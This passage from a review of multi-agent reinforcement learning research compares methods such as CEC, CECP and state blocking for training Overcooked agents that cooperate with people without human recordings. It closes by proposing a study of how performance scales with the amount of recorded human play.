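so its partner is always a copy of itself, but the kitchen keeps changing. The generator starts from the wall plans of the five original layouts, then moves the pots, dispensers and serving counters, and rotates the result. It excludes the original layouts themselves and places the essential objects where the cooks can reach them. Training lasts three billion steps. A habit such as walking to the third tile from the left is useless in most of these kitchens, so the agent has to learn more general ones, such as getting out of its partner's way.

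*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* compares CEC with self-play, FCP and E3T. E3T is a form of self-play in which the partner sometimes acts at random and the agent learns to predict the partner's actions. Forty people tested the agents on Counter Circuit and another forty on Coordination Ring, in games of 200 steps.

Without training on the test layouts, CEC scored significantly higher than FCP (p < .001) but lower than E3T, both of which had trained on them. Participants nevertheless rated CEC the most adaptive, the most consistent and the least frustrating agent, and it collided with them least often. The researchers suggest that an agent that adapts to people may score less when those people play badly. A version of CEC trained for another 100 million steps on the test layout received significantly better ratings than E3T.

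On 100 newly generated kitchens, with other AI agents as partners, FCP and E3T scored zero. Each had been trained in only one kitchen, so the scores are weak evidence of how well they cooperate, but they do show why a single-kitchen agent would be impractical in many different homes.

### Adding a partner pool

CEC meets many kitchens but only one kind of partner. CECP varies both, by maximizing

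$$\mathbb{E}_{m,\,\pi_P}\big[J(\pi_C,\pi_P;m)\big],$$

where $\pi_C$ is the cooperator and $\pi_P$ is a partner from a frozen pool. The pool consists of six CEC agents, each saved at an early, a middle and a late stage of training.

The CEC researchers had tried to combine varied kitchens with varied partners, but their standard networks did not perform well. To address this, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* adds a training task in which the cooperator predicts the next state of the kitchen from the game so far and its own action. The next state also depends on what the partner does, so the network has to learn something about the partner to predict well. Without this task, the cooperator performed worse with unfamiliar AI partners.

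The network also learned to represent its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the top pot held two onions and the pot on the right held one. With a well-trained partner, the cooperator put its onion in the nearer pot on the right and relied on its partner to bring more. With a less trained partner, it usually chose the top pot so that at least one soup would start cooking.

In the human study, 73 people each played six games, one with each agent, on either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP scored significantly higher than FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, CEC and PACE, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. Participants also found CECP more adaptive and less frustrating than the other agents.

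This is strong evidence that an agent doesn't need recordings to work well with people on the original layouts. It doesn't show that recordings add nothing, because the comparison included neither PPO-BC nor human-adaptive GAMMA. The researchers had already trained a clone that could have served as PPO-BC's training partner. The human study also left out Multi-strategy Counter, where PPO-BC had done best.

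### Partners that have to find another way

State blocking creates varied partners in a single kitchen by making some situations costly. A pair of agents trains with the usual reward $R$ minus a penalty for getting close to a chosen state $\tilde s$:

$$\tilde R = R - \frac{\alpha}{\lVert s' - \tilde s\rVert + \epsilon}.$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If in $\tilde s$ a cook is carrying an onion through the left-hand corridor, the pair may learn to go round the other way or pass onions across the counter. The penalty changes from game to game. The partners can see which state to avoid, but the cooperator cannot, and it earns only the ordinary reward. Half of the cooperator's partners come from this group and half are copies of itself.

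Some states are much worse to block than others. A partner that avoids picking up dishes is nearly useless, while one that avoids a corridor can still cook well. Kang and colleagues therefore choose states with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta\Delta V}$, where $\Delta V$ is the expected reward lost by blocking the state. They raise $\beta$ from 0 to 1 during training. If blocking the corridor loses 1 point and blocking the dishes loses 5, the two are equally likely to be chosen at first, but by the end the corridor is $e^4 \approx 55$ times as likely.

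On Counter Circuit, cooperators from separate training runs averaged 168 points together. Without the blocked partners, the average was 38, so these partners account for most of the benefit.

Kang and colleagues then had 40 people each play 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven agents on each of the five original layouts. The agents were state blocking, self-play, FCP, MEP, E3T, CEC and GAMMA. State blocking scored highest on every layout and had the fewest collisions per delivery. They do not mention human data for GAMMA.

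Some of these baselines may be weak. MEP had a pool of four agents, and FCP trained for 30 million steps, compared with a billion in its original study. Kang and colleagues list five environments for CEC. This could mean the five wall plans its generator uses, or that CEC trained in only five kitchens, which would defeat its purpose. They also tuned state blocking separately for each layout.

The newest human studies therefore cannot say whether these methods beat an agent that uses recordings. Four others did include an agent trained with a clone:

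| Study | People | Included a clone-trained agent? | How it compared with agents that used no recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | yes | beat self-play and a population of three |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | yes | lost to FCP |
| Liang and colleagues | 80 | yes | lost to MEP on Counter Circuit, beat it on Multi-strategy Counter |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40 | yes | lost to GOAT on both of those layouts |
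| *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* | 80 | no | – |
| *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* | 73 | no | – |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | no | – |

GOAT's result is the most relevant to the harder layout, Multi-strategy Counter, because GOAT used only simulated agents. Its win suggests that a good enough method of this kind can overcome PPO-BC's advantage there. The remaining comparison is with human-adaptive GAMMA, which uses the recordings better than PPO-BC does.

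### Human knowledge in other forms

Some methods that train without recorded games still depend on human data. Chirra and colleagues used coding agents to write Overcooked policies, and those agents rely on language models trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The models don't seem to have simply memorized the benchmark, since GPT-6 Astra could not correctly name any of the six OvercookedV2 layouts where its programs did well.

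In Hanabi, the researchers gave the coding agents a written description of conventions that human players use. The resulting programs played better than earlier methods with a bot that follows those conventions. The researchers then trained another agent by self-play while encouraging it to choose the same actions as one of the programs. This agent scored highest with both the convention-following bot and bots trained on records of human games. A page of written rules may replace some recordings when people can state their conventions, as Hanabi players can. Overcooked players would find it harder to describe when they pause or how they step around each other. The tests used bots, so nobody yet knows how well these agents work with people.

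Larger teams make recordings harder to replace and to collect. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, studied teams of two people and one agent, where the agent must also fit in with how the two people work together. Recordings of two-player games contain no examples of this. Their method trains without recordings, and their study with 30 people produced 90 recorded games that others can now use.

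### The missing curve

Nobody appears to have published a curve showing how scores with real people change with the amount of recorded Overcooked play. The nearest result is a remark in the GAMMA paper about adjusting both of GAMMA's networks on human games, which worked on Counter Circuit but failed on Multi-strategy Counter. Liang and colleagues blamed a shortage of data, reporting 37 games for Counter Circuit and 11 for Multi-strategy Counter. Those counts do not match the paper's description of its datasets, which contain similar amounts of play for the two layouts, so it is hard to attribute the failure to the amount of data alone.

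Simulated driving does have such a curve, which flattened after about 30 minutes of recordings. But the cars in that test were replays that could not react, and a cook must coordinate with a partner much more closely than most drivers do.

To measure the curve for Overcooked, researchers could record 64 three-minute games on each of three layouts: Coordination Ring, Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. That would take just under ten hours of play. If a different pair played each game, the recordings would also cover a wide range of people.

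The researchers would train PPO-BC and human-adaptive GAMMA on 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 recorded games. They would repeat the smaller sizes with different selections of games, because two games by unusual players could give a misleading result. All the agents would need the same network, memory and number of training steps. GAMMA trained without recordings would give the score for zero games, and CECP and GOAT would show what the best methods achieve without human data. The researchers would also train an agent with a partner that pauses and makes mistakes as often as the clone does, but at random, to test whether random pauses and mistakes work as well as human ones.

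New participants would then play with several of the agents in random order, and the analysis would treat each person as one unit of evidence. Suppose the difference between one person's scores with two agents has a standard deviation of 30 points. Detecting an average difference of 10 points, or half a soup, with 80% probability would then take

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 30^2}{10^2} \approx 71$$

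people per layout. Detecting an 8-point difference, about the size of human-adaptive GAMMA's lead over PPO-BC on Multi-strategy Counter, would take about 110.

If the agent stopped improving after four recorded games, it would probably be learning something simple from them, such as how often people pause or which soup they prefer. If it kept improving as games were added, that would suggest it benefits from seeing more kinds of people. Comparing 16 games by 16 pairs with 16 games by two pairs could test this while holding the amount of play fixed.
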